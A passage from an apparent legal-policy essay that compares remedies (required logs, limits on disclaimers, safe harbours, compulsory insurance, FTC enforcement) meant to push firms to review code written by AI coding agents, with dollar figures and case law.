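Lawmakers could strengthen the incentive to review in several ways. The table applies each to the $60 review, starting from the weakened incentives described above.

| Remedy | How it could make the review worthwhile | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required logs | If better evidence doubled the share of victims who recover to 60%, review would save $72 | Firms may record approvals without reviewing anything |
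| Limits on disclaimers | If caps had to allow at least 60% of the loss, review would save $72 | Suppliers would raise prices for every customer |
| Safe harbour for documented review | The company would know which review protects it | Paperwork could earn the same protection |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers could charge less to companies that review | Insurers must be willing to sell the cover and able to check the reviews |
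| Public enforcement | A 1% chance of a $5,000 fine for skipping review would add $50 to the $12 saved under a cap | Regulators can inspect only a few firms |

Requiring firms to keep logs is the best place to start, because insurers, regulators and courts need to know what a firm did. Herbosch argues that keeping logs could be part of a deployer's duty of care, and that putting the burden of proof on defendants would also encourage firms to keep them. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk AI systems, but that category probably doesn't include most coding agents. In the clinic case, a useful rule would make the company record who tested the reminder function and what happened, but it would not need to require the same detail for a new button colour.

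Limits on disclaimers would help the clinic most. A general ban on low caps would also stop a florist from choosing cheap software with little protection, which may be a sensible choice. A legislature could let a supplier rely on its cap only if it had reviewed high-risk changes properly. A supplier that skipped the $60 review would then be exposed to the full $120. Many American courts can already void a cap for gross negligence, but not for ordinary carelessness. In England, a later failure to review does not affect whether a cap was reasonable.

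A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it follows a defined practice. Ball suggests that companies or a standards body could set best practices for AI safety, and that companies meeting them should be safe from lawsuits. A company with a better idea could ignore the standard and accept the risk. Similarly, an Ohio law has since 2018 given businesses a defence in data breach cases if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework.

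A fixed standard would appeal to firms that don't know how much review a court will demand. But it could quickly become outdated as agents and AI reviewers improve, and a firm that met it would have no legal reason to do more. It would also be unfair to European patients, who can now recover damages for a defective product however carefully the company reviewed it. A presumption of reasonable care, which the patient could rebut by showing that the review was superficial, would give firms some certainty with less harm to victims.

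Compulsory insurance deals most directly with firms that cannot pay. Massachusetts introduced it for drivers in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. Insurance would guarantee the start-up's injured patients some compensation, up to the policy's limit. It would improve care only if the premium depended on how the start-up reviewed its code. If every firm paid the same premium, insurance could reduce care, because the start-up would no longer risk even its own $200,000. Insurance would also be hard to require because many insurers refuse to sell it. CSIS proposes creating a national database of AI incidents to help insurers set prices and licensing independent bodies to check customers' safeguards. Under its proposal, the federal government would cover only catastrophic losses that the private market could not absorb.

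Public enforcement doesn't depend on a victim who knows what happened and can afford to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. That test resembles the Hand formula. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that the test can apply to careless data security. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court refused to enforce an order that told a laboratory to adopt a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague. An order about agents' code would need to be more specific, for example by requiring a person to test every change that deletes customers' files.

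In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. Those inquiries may affect how the two companies test and describe their agents, but they put little pressure on a deployer such as the scheduling company. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so a small firm could reasonably put off reviewing its agents' work until the agency noticed the firm.

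The FTC's power over deceptive practices may be easier to use against deployers. If the scheduling company told clinics that a programmer checks every update and then merged the agent's changes unread, the agency would only have to show that the claim was misleading and mattered to customers, not decide how much review was reasonable. A company could avoid that risk by making no promise about review, unless clinics refused to buy software without one.
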